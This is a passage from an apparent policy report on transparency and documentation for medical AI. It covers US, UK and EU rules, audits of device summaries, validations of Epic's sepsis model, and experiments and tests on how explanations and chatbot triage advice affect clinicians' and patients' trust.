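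The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, describes how a maker can meet the condition. The software or its labeling should state the intended use, users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language the logic, the data behind it and the test results. It should also flag missing information about a particular patient. These recommendations overlap a good deal with the source attributes. Under the revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

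The weak point is that makers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies. If a maker concludes that doctors can review its tool's reasoning, it does not have to send the explanation to the FDA, and no official reads it unless someone complains. A list of the five inputs that most influenced a score may seem to give doctors a basis for review but still mislead them, as Ghassemi and colleagues warned.

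Makers of AI that is clearly a device, such as software that reads X-rays, must supply labeling with the intended use, warnings and instructions. The FDA publishes a summary of each device it clears by comparison with an earlier product, but these summaries vary in how much they include about testing. In June 2024 the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts issued joint principles on transparency for such devices. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 went further. It included a sample model card and recommended that makers tell users how a model works, which patients' data it was developed on and how it performs in different groups. FDA guidance does not bind makers, though a company that ignores it risks a slower review.

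Updates need their own documents because the original ones may no longer describe the tool a hospital is running a year later. Makers can now ask the FDA to approve a plan for changes in advance, and then make those changes without a new application each time. The agency recommends that makers tell users what changed and how the changes affected performance.

### Two safety cases in England

In England, two standards for managing hazards apply to health IT in the NHS, whether or not it uses AI. DCB0129 covers the maker, and DCB0160 covers the organization that installs and uses the system. Both require a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk, who must approve the safety work.

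The maker and the hospital each produce three documents. The first is a plan for managing risk. The second is a hazard log, a running list of the ways the system could harm a patient, with the causes, safeguards and remaining risk of each. The third is a safety case report, which uses the log as evidence that the remaining risks are acceptable. The maker gives its report to the hospital, which writes one for its own wards.

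The log entry for the potassium form might give the hazard as a doctor mistaking the size of the drip bag for the dose. The worst likely result is one patient's death, which the guidance accompanying the standards classes as "major", one step below "catastrophic". If the maker judges the likelihood "medium", the guidance's sample grid gives a risk of 3 out of 5, which is undesirable. The maker then renames the field and adds a dose limit that the software can enforce. If that lowers the likelihood to "very low", the risk is 2, and the maker may accept it if reducing it further would cost more than it is worth.

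The ratings are judgments, and an optimistic team can lower any of them by a step. The exercise is useful mainly because someone has to write down each hazard and name a safeguard. Cerner's unknown queue would have belonged in a hazard log, with a daily check as its safeguard.

Splitting the work between two standards also helps because a maker cannot foresee how each hospital will set up its software, a problem that American documentation mostly ignores. The "quick list" behind the four-year-old's overdose was safe enough on adult wards, but DCB0160 calls for a new hazard assessment when such a system is extended to children. However, investigators have found that some hospitals did not follow the standards.

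Hardly anyone outside the two organizations sees these documents. No regulator has to approve a safety case before a system goes live, and nobody has to publish one, so a hospital cannot easily check how another hospital dealt with the same hazard in the same product. A safety case may also contain little about accuracy. It can include a convincing argument that staff will catch a model's mistakes without giving the number of mistakes to expect in, for example, women over 85. A buyer of medical AI would want both the hazard log and the model card.

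NHS England has been reviewing both standards, whose current versions date from 2018, before hospitals began using ambient scribes. In its 2025 guidance on scribes, it tells NHS organizations to get the maker's safety documents and complete their own before using a scribe.

The MHRA is separately responsible for medical device law. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare, chaired by Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist who studies medical AI, to advise on new rules. The commission's recommendations are due in 2026. It asked for evidence on how to keep AI safe after it enters use and how to divide responsibility between makers, health services and clinicians. The division of responsibility matters for documentation because, if a doctor overlooks a limit that the maker listed on page 40, somebody has to decide whether the warning was enough.

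### What EU law requires, and from when

Most medical AI sold to hospitals in the European Union falls under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment usually needs a certificate from a notified body, an organization that governments appoint to check devices before sale. The maker gives the notified body a long technical file with the design, test results and clinical evidence. Hospitals receive the instructions for use, which must cover the device's purpose, intended patients and users, performance, remaining risks and the computer equipment it needs. Makers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for the highest-risk class of devices, which includes few software products.

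The EU's AI Act will add to this. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's approval. Article 13 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to give the organizations that use them instructions covering, among other things:

- the system's purpose, and its level of accuracy, with the measures used
- foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health
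- how it performs for particular groups of people, where appropriate
- what data it needs, and how to interpret its output
- how people should oversee it, and what maintenance it needs

This is fairly close to the American list, with two differences. Article 13 requires the system itself to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, which a document alone may not achieve. A notified body will also examine the instructions as part of its assessment, whereas ONC's certifiers did not judge whether a model card was adequate.

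These duties will apply to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. They were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. A system already on the market by the new date will fall under them only if its maker later changes the design significantly, so a hospital could be using an AI device in 2030 whose maker has never had to write Article 13 instructions for it.

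Makers argue that the overlap between the AI Act and medical device law makes them pay twice for much the same paperwork. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amending device law so that most of the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The complaint has some merit, because device law already requires evidence of performance and a plan for monitoring. But device law is less explicit than the AI Act about accuracy for particular groups of patients, so merging the two would need to preserve that requirement.

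Patients get little from these requirements. The AI Act requires an organization to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, and gives them a right to an explanation of some decisions, but these provisions cover a separate list of uses. The list includes emergency triage but not the reading of scans. A hospital would therefore have to tell a patient that software ranked them in the emergency department, but the Act would not require it to say that software read their X-ray. National law or the hospital's own policy may require that disclosure. Since August 2026, chatbot makers have had to make clear to people that they are talking to a machine.

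### Contracts that kept faults secret

The documents described so far all come from the maker or the hospital that installed the system. But users discover most faults, and in 2012 the Institute of Medicine found that their contracts often stopped them from sharing what they knew. The Cures Act dealt with this for certified software. Under ONC's 2020 rule, a maker that wants certification may not prohibit or restrict communication about its product's usability, interoperability or security, users' experiences with it, how people have used it, or the maker's related business practices.

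The rule also covers screenshots, which can show a confusing order form more clearly than words. A doctor can publish a picture of the form, and the maker may object only on limited grounds, for example if someone has altered the image. Makers may still keep some things confidential, such as products in development and parts of the software that users never see. These exceptions don't apply when someone reports a hazard or an injury to a government agency, an accrediting body or a patient safety organization. Makers may not enforce older contract clauses that conflict with the rule.

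The researchers who could not publish which prescribing system had which error rate could probably do so today, if the products were certified. HTI-5 keeps the protection that would allow this. It amends other conditions on makers, such as those on testing and data reporting. The separate ban on information blocking, which stops makers and hospitals from withholding patients' data, is also unchanged for now because ONC delayed its decisions on changing it, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

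The protection binds only makers of certified software, so a company that sells a hospital a separate AI tool, the fastest-growing part of the market, can still write a secrecy clause. It does not cancel "hold harmless" clauses, and it does not give hospitals a reason to speak publicly about faults. A hospital that depends on one company for every order, result and prescription may prefer to report a fault to the help desk and hope for a fix in the next update, which does not help other hospitals with the same screen.

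## Audits of the documents and independent tests of the products

Researchers score a maker's documents against a checklist to check whether they leave out information a hospital needs. The figures the maker publishes may not hold for the hospital's own patients, and researchers can find that out only by testing the product themselves.

### What FDA summaries leave out

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries of 691 AI devices from before August 2023. Of these summaries, 47 percent omitted the study design and 53 percent omitted the sample size. The median reported sample size was 300. Only 24 percent of the summaries gave the device's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and 22 percent gave its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies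 as healthy. Three summaries reported patient outcomes.

A hospital that has only one of these two figures can't work out how many of a device's alarms will be false.

Among devices cleared from 2021 on, 19 percent of summaries compared performance between groups such as men and women, up from 2.5 percent before, but the share with results from a safety assessment fell from 37 to 13 percent. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined summaries for the 168 devices authorized in 2024. Of those summaries, 29 percent included both sensitivity and specificity, 43 percent included the sex of the people tested, and 15 percent included their race or ethnicity. Other researchers scored 1,012 summaries for transparency, covering devices up to the end of 2024, and the average was 3.3 out of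 17. Scores rose by about 0.9 points after the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles of good practice in 2021.

Makers send the FDA more information than it publishes, so a device may have been well tested even if its public summary gives little detail. But a hospital can't tell from such a summary whether it was. Published research fills some of the gap, since Lin and colleagues found peer-reviewed papers on 39 percent of the devices.

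Very little of that research concerns patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device on the FDA's list as of December 2025. They linked 34 devices to a trial, and in three of the trials the main measure was something that matters directly to patients, such as survival. Companies had sponsored 32 of the 34. The title probably overstates the gap, because the researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed a trial that a maker ran later or registered under another name. But even if they missed nine in ten of the trials that measured patient outcomes, only about 30 devices would have had one.

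### European products

European makers give their test results to a notified body, and the public sees little of them. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues used public material to try to answer 55 questions about each of the 14 radiology AI products in the EU's second-highest risk class that were on sale in January 2023. The questions included where the training images came from and which patients the product might not suit. A full answer earned one point and a partial answer half a point.

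Vara, a German program for breast screening, scored highest, with 33.5 points, or 61 percent. SenseCare Lung Pro, a Chinese program that looks for lung nodules, scored 3.5 points, or 6 percent. The median was 29 percent. Every maker stated what kind of image its product reads and what output it gives. Five gave results for different groups of patients, one described the harm that a wrong output could do, and none explained how it would watch for bias after the sale.

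These marks are rough because one researcher awarded all of them, spent at most ten minutes on each maker's website, and left out paywalled papers and papers with no company author. They therefore describe what a patient or journalist could learn in an afternoon. A determined buyer could learn more, and a hospital that buys the product also receives instructions for use.

Buyers have more published evidence to read than they used to. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found peer-reviewed papers on 66 percent of 173 radiology AI products approved in Europe in 2023, compared with 36 percent of 100 products in 2020. Of the 421 papers they added, 45 percent were independent of the maker. Most papers measured how well the software reads images by itself. Only 31 percent of products had published evidence on a later step, such as whether radiologists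 made better diagnoses with the software.

The EU has been building a public register of devices called Eudamed. In *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (2026), researchers comparing such products still had to rely on makers' own descriptions, because the register was not yet filled and had no details of how makers had tested their products. They recommended the FDA's database as a model, although the American auditors had found it very incomplete.

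### Epic's model briefs

American hospitals get many of their predictive tools from the company that supplies their record system, and most of these tools never go through the FDA. Epic, the largest such company, writes a "model brief" for each tool, like the leaflet in a box of medicine. In March 2021, almost four years before the federal model cards became compulsory, Lu, Callahan and colleagues collected the briefs for Epic's 12 most widely adopted tools for their paper *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (2022).

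They combined 15 published guidelines on how to describe a model into a single list of 220 items. Four reviewers checked each brief against the list, and a fifth settled disagreements. The median brief covered 39 percent of the items that applied to it, and the best covered 47 percent.

No maker could reasonably cover 220 items, 77 of which appear in only one guideline, so the percentage matters less than which items were missing. All 12 briefs explained what the tool was for and gave its area under the curve, an overall measure of how well a tool ranks patients by risk. Five gave sensitivity and one gave specificity. Four described a test on patients from outside the development data, and four gave results for separate groups of patients. None gave a margin of error. The reviewers were lenient, counting a brief as describing how to test the tool locally if it told hospitals to contact Epic's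 support staff about it.

Epic's data scientists read an early version of the audit and added margins of error and details of how the models handle missing data to the briefs. An outside audit can therefore get a maker to improve its documents, but it can't show whether the figures in them are right. Other researchers were already disputing the figure for a tool described in one of the 12 briefs.

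### The sepsis score at Michigan

Epic's sepsis model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. Epic's fact sheet gave an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. On this measure, a perfect model would get 1 and tossing a coin would get 0.5.

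In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 7 percent of those stays. The researchers excluded scores recorded after a clinician had stepped in, since an alert at that point is no use. The model's area under the curve was 0.63.

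At Michigan's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis and triggered alerts for 18 percent of all patients.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 157 | 180 |
| No alert | 47 | 773 | 820 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

For every 1,000 stays, the model flagged 180 patients, of whom 23 had or would develop sepsis, so staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find each one. Picking 180 patients at random would have found about 13 of the 70 patients with sepsis, about ten fewer than the model. Doctors had already noticed many of the 23. The Michigan researchers found that patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time made up 7 percent of sepsis cases, or about 5 in every 1,000 stays. The model therefore flagged about 36 patients for each one whose treatment an alert could have brought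 forward.

Epic's figure was higher mainly because its developers had tested the model on an easier task. They had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and hospitals differ a good deal in what they bill for. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so the score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. A brief that gave the area under the curve without explaining these two choices would have misled a buyer even though the figure was correct.

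### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" set-up without the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. It also said they had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, when a higher one would have spared ward doctors most of the false alarms (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic also pointed to a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*).

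Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the hospital actually used a threshold of 6 on its wards, and that many others used 5 or 6. A higher threshold would have missed more than 67 percent of the cases. The area under the curve, the figure in dispute, summarizes performance at all thresholds, so choosing a different one could not raise it from 0.63 to 0.76.

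Epic's point about tuning is better, because the model's performance did depend on where it ran. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the area under the curve ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across all outside tests. The model therefore performed as well as stated in the fact sheet at some hospitals and no better than chance at others. Performance could also change over time at a single hospital. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose sharply even though canceled operations had left them with fewer patients.

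The lower death rate is harder to assess, because hospitals often change their sepsis care in other ways when they switch on a model. A later Michigan study further weakened the case for the model by finding that the score couldn't tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones before treatment began, when a prediction could still help (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)).

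### The second version

Epic released a new model in November 2022, seventeen months after the Michigan result. The first version gave each input a fixed weight that was the same in every hospital. The second combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Epic also replaced the billing codes with a standard clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains.

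*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the two versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Staff saw alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently. The new version did better in all four systems, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the results supported Epic's own figure for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86. For the comparison below, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

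| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case due within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis patients without a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60 percent of its cases.

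The third and fourth rows measure the burden of false alarms differently. The third counts each patient once, however many times the score crosses the threshold, and treats the alert as correct if sepsis occurs at any later point in the stay. The fourth counts every 15-minute score above the threshold and treats it as correct only if sepsis occurs in the next 12 hours. A maker could accurately report either "one in four" or "one in 26" for Oregon. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number that staff receive, but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

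The last row reflects a limitation that Epic disclosed. In a patient's first hour, the model gives erratic scores until there is a blood count, so the researchers left out everyone who met the definition of sepsis before then. Of 100 sepsis patients at Michigan, 30 had no usable score, and the model caught 42 of the other 70, or 60 percent. Doctors were probably treating many of those 30 already, so the missing alerts may have done them little harm. Still, the 60 percent figure applies only to patients with a usable score, so a hospital can't expect the model to catch 60 of every 100 sepsis patients.

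All four systems had retrained the model on their own data, so the study doesn't show how it performs in a hospital that hasn't done so. The alerts may also have made the results look better than they were, because an alert can lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. The sepsis rate stayed about the same after the switch, which suggests this effect was small. The New Jersey study of Epic's deterioration score looked at deaths, but this one did not.

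Independent testing probably helped to get the old version replaced, though the timing alone can't prove it. By Epic's count, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations were still using the old one, even though it was public by then that the old version had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan.

### A score that predicted cost

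The Michigan researchers tested whether the sepsis model's predictions came true, but a score can pass that test and still direct care to the wrong people. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as more time with nurses. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed.

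In an invented example, two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart failure. One sees a specialist every month, which costs $12,000 a year. The other can't easily get time off work, so goes only twice a year, which costs $5,000. A score trained on cost ranks the first patient higher, and its prediction will be correct because that patient will cost more again next year.

Black patients in the study were more often in the second patient's position, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They then worked with the maker on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. Almarie and colleagues cite the case as an example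 of designers building unequal access to care into clinical decisions.

Documentation would have helped here only if a reader had questioned what the product predicted. A model card would have correctly described the output as predicted cost, and a careful reader might have asked whether cost is the same as need. To measure the bias, however, the researchers needed the scores, race and medical records of the same patients. Makers rarely give outsiders all of this data, and this team got it from a hospital that used the product.

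### Test orders for record systems

Researchers can also test ordinary record software without waiting for patients to be harmed. The Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit that rates hospitals, runs a test in which staff enter orders for made-up patients into their hospital's system and note which warnings appear. The orders include drug doses and combinations that have injured or killed real patients. Because the test uses the system as the hospital has set it up, it can reveal a missing dose limit or a switched-off alert, which the maker's tests of the product cannot.

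*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 54 percent in 2009 to 66 percent in 2018. Scores on basic checks, such as whether the patient is allergic to the drug, rose from 70 to 86 percent. Scores on more advanced checks, such as whether a dose suits the patient's laboratory results, rose from 30 to 46 percent. In 2018 the typical system therefore still gave no proper warning for about a third of the test's dangerous orders. It also missed more than half of those that required it to look at other parts of the record, such as the potassium order for the woman with weak kidneys.

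The score doesn't measure harm, because a pharmacist or nurse may stop an order that the software let through. Hospitals also choose whether to take part and know that they are being tested, so the average for all American hospitals could well be lower. A hospital could also raise its score by switching on every possible alert, which would annoy doctors until they ignored them. Even so, the test uses a known number of dangerous orders, so it can show what share of them the software caught, which incident reports and model briefs can't.

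### A chatbot's advice on urgency

Patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have no purchasing committee to test it for them. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, whose advice includes how soon to see a doctor. The company had developed it alongside its own benchmark, HealthBench, which includes questions about emergencies. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it independently within weeks of the launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

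Doctors wrote 30 cases, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and one that added examination and test results. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the problem, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. Each of the 60 texts had 16 variants, which produced 960 answers. Three physicians had agreed beforehand on the right advice, from staying at home to going straight to an emergency department.

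The chatbot did well with moderately urgent problems and badly with the least and most urgent ones. It advised 65 percent of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. Of 64 answers about emergencies, 33 (52 percent) advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

The 52 percent figure comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and the asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the chatbot got all 128 answers right. Over all six conditions, it was wrong in 33 of 192 answers, or 17 percent. That figure is no more representative than 52 percent, since nobody knows which emergencies people bring to the chatbot. It is more useful to know that the chatbot recognized emergencies that were obvious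 from the start but missed one that was still getting worse. In the asthma case, it listed a blood result as an early sign of failing breathing, but then reasoned that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

In borderline cases, the chatbot's advice shifted in 13 percent of answers when relatives played down the symptoms, compared with 3 percent when they did not. The chatbot also showed its crisis line banner too unpredictably for users to rely on it. When one patient described suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers, but it appeared in none of the 16 after the researchers added normal blood test results to the same account.

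The researchers made the chatbot choose one of four levels, whereas in ordinary conversation it might have hedged or asked a question. Real users also describe their symptoms less clearly than doctors do, which would probably make its advice worse. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three general chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7 percent of 150 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3 percent and Grok 4.1 in 13.3 percent. Among the high-risk cases, the figures were 8, 16 and 22 percent. These rates are much lower than those for ChatGPT Health, but the cases and the products differ, so they don't show that ChatGPT Health has improved. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested one version at one time, and OpenAI can change the model at any time.

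### Do hospitals check for themselves?

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the sepsis model on its own patients. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports how many hospitals do this with their predictive tools, based on a 2023 national survey. About 65 percent of hospitals used such tools, mostly from the maker of their record system. Of the hospitals that used them, 61 percent had checked them for accuracy on local data and 44 percent had checked them for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have made these checks.

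Other surveys give somewhat different figures. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, an October 2026 review, cites one in which 53 percent of hospitals checked accuracy and 49 percent checked bias, and another in which the figures were 71 and 57 percent among hospitals that had adopted AI. The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different groups of hospitals. The wording also affects them. The national survey asks what proportion of its predictive tools a hospital has evaluated, and *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) counts a hospital as checking if it has evaluated "most or all" of them. A hospital that tested six of its ten tools would count, even if its sepsis model was one of the other four. Hospital managers gave the answers, and nobody seems to have verified them. In all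 these surveys, hospitals check for accuracy more often than for bias, and a large minority check neither.

Small hospitals may have too few cases to check a product well. Suppose a rural hospital has 1,000 stays a year and 30 patients with sepsis, and a score catches 18 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 60 percent, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 42 to 78 percent. The hospital would need several years of data to tell a good score from a mediocre one, and the maker might replace the model in the meantime. Published tests from similar places are more useful to such hospitals than a local check. The four systems in the 2026 sepsis study, however, were all large.

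There is much less evidence on whether clinicians read the documents. ONC justified dropping the model cards partly by claiming that clinicians rarely opened them. The companies that make record systems hold the click counts, but published counts are hard to find. These counts would be useful only if they separated ward doctors from the few people who choose a hospital's tools.

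## Experiments and surveys on whether transparency changes trust

Researchers can study what clinicians do with information about a tool by showing it to them in an experiment, without knowing how often they open the tool's documents. Most of these experiments test explanations, the reasons shown with a single output. Experiments with patients mostly test disclosure, often a single line telling them that AI was involved in their care. The more useful studies check whether people relied on a tool more when it was right and less when it was wrong, but many check only whether they trusted it more.

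### Heat maps and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of patients who could not breathe properly. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, three from a sound model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

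Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps for such a model highlighted features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density, which is common in old people.

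| | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 73.0% |
| With the sound model | 75.9% |
| With the sound model and heat maps | 77.4% |
| With the biased model | 61.7% |
| With the biased model and heat maps | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered about 2 of those points. That gain may be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the fault obvious on purpose, expecting clinicians to notice that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image and to ignore it.

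These clinicians were answering a web survey and might have looked more carefully if they had been treating real patients. However, half of the predictions they saw came from the biased model, which is probably more than a hospital would encounter, so they had more chances than usual to become suspicious.

### More trust and better-placed trust

Explanations can make people trust a tool more without helping them to see when it is wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured both effects with 257 medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student read 15 cases, each with five possible drugs, and divided 100 points among the drugs by how likely each was to be right. The student then saw a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o and divided the points again. Some students, chosen at random, also saw the model's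 reasons.

The payments rewarded students for reporting their uncertainty honestly. Each time students divided 100 points among the five drugs, they earned 2 yuan for putting all the points on the right drug, nothing for putting them all on a wrong one, and 1.2 yuan for giving each drug 20 points. GPT-4o was right in 73 percent of cases, and the students scored 62 percent on a similar test without it.

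The first two rows below show the average number of points students put on the right drug. The third row is invented, to show what an explanation would achieve if students could also use it to spot bad advice.

| | Advice right (73% of cases) | Advice wrong (27% of cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 87.4 | 14.3 | 67.7 |
| Explanation | 93.7 | 9.4 | 70.9 |
| Explanation that helps to expose errors (invented) | 93.7 | 30.0 | 76.5 |

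With the real explanations, students trusted the model more and moved toward its advice whether it was good or bad. They did about 3 points better only because the advice was usually good. With the invented explanation, students follow good advice more and bad advice less, so their trust is better placed. Both explanations would probably look successful in an opinion survey.

For a tool this accurate, explanations helped on average, although Khanna and colleagues call their result a paradox. If explanations kept adding 6.3 points when the advice was right and removing 4.9 when it was wrong, they would do net harm only if the tool was right less than about 44 percent of the time (4.9 ÷ 11.2). The harm fell mainly on students who were initially right. After wrong advice, these students left 35.7 points on the right drug if the advice came without reasons and 21.3 if it came with them. The model's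 reasons were as fluent for a wrong drug as for the right one, so students could not judge the advice by the quality of the writing.

Some students also saw the model's confidence, in the form "70 percent drug B, 30 percent drug A". Showing confidence is often proposed as a cure for overtrust, and without explanations it did seem to help when the advice was wrong. Students who saw the percentages kept 18.2 points on the right drug, against 10.4 for those who saw a single recommendation, perhaps partly because the second drug was sometimes the right one. But when the advice was right, students who saw the percentages put about 3 fewer points on the right drug, which roughly canceled the benefit overall. Adding an explanation to the percentages reduced the points kept on the right drug when the advice was wrong from 18.2 to 11.6.

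The researchers conclude that explanations do more damage alongside percentages than alongside a plain recommendation, but the margins of error on the two losses, 6.6 and 3.1 points, are too wide to be sure. They propose showing explanations only when the model is very confident. That depends on whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and someone would have to test this and publish the results.

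### Doctors, students and the public

Medical students know less than the doctors who use these tools at work, and experience may protect people from a plausible but wrong explanation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

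Members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They did this with and without help from an AI model that was right about 10 of the 12. One group saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. The other participants also saw a heat map, photographs of similar moles, or a paragraph of reasons written by a language model. The table shows how much AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

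| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also hurt most when it was wrong. Written reasons worked best overall because the AI was right five times in six. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when it was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so by this measure they would do more harm than good if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58 percent. People also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. The written reasons often made people more confident in a wrong answer, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it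 help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

The doctors had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without AI, they put the right disease first in 11.5 percent of cases, and AI raised that by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. The researchers concluded that doctors check an explanation against what they already know, while other people use it to form their opinion.

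That may well be so, but the experiment could hardly have shown otherwise, because the doctors were right about only one case in nine and had very few correct answers that a bad prediction could turn wrong. The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence, because they did the same task and relied on the AI more than the doctors did. Jabbour's clinicians started at 73 percent accuracy, which left much more room for bad predictions to do harm, and their accuracy fell.

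With written reasons, the doctors' confidence better matched whether they were right. Without AI, the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match), but with written reasons the correlation rose to 0.49. Accuracy improved by 17.7 points with written reasons and by 25.8 with the prediction alone, though that difference could be chance. Better-matched confidence could matter in a clinic even if the first answer is no better, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a dermatologist.

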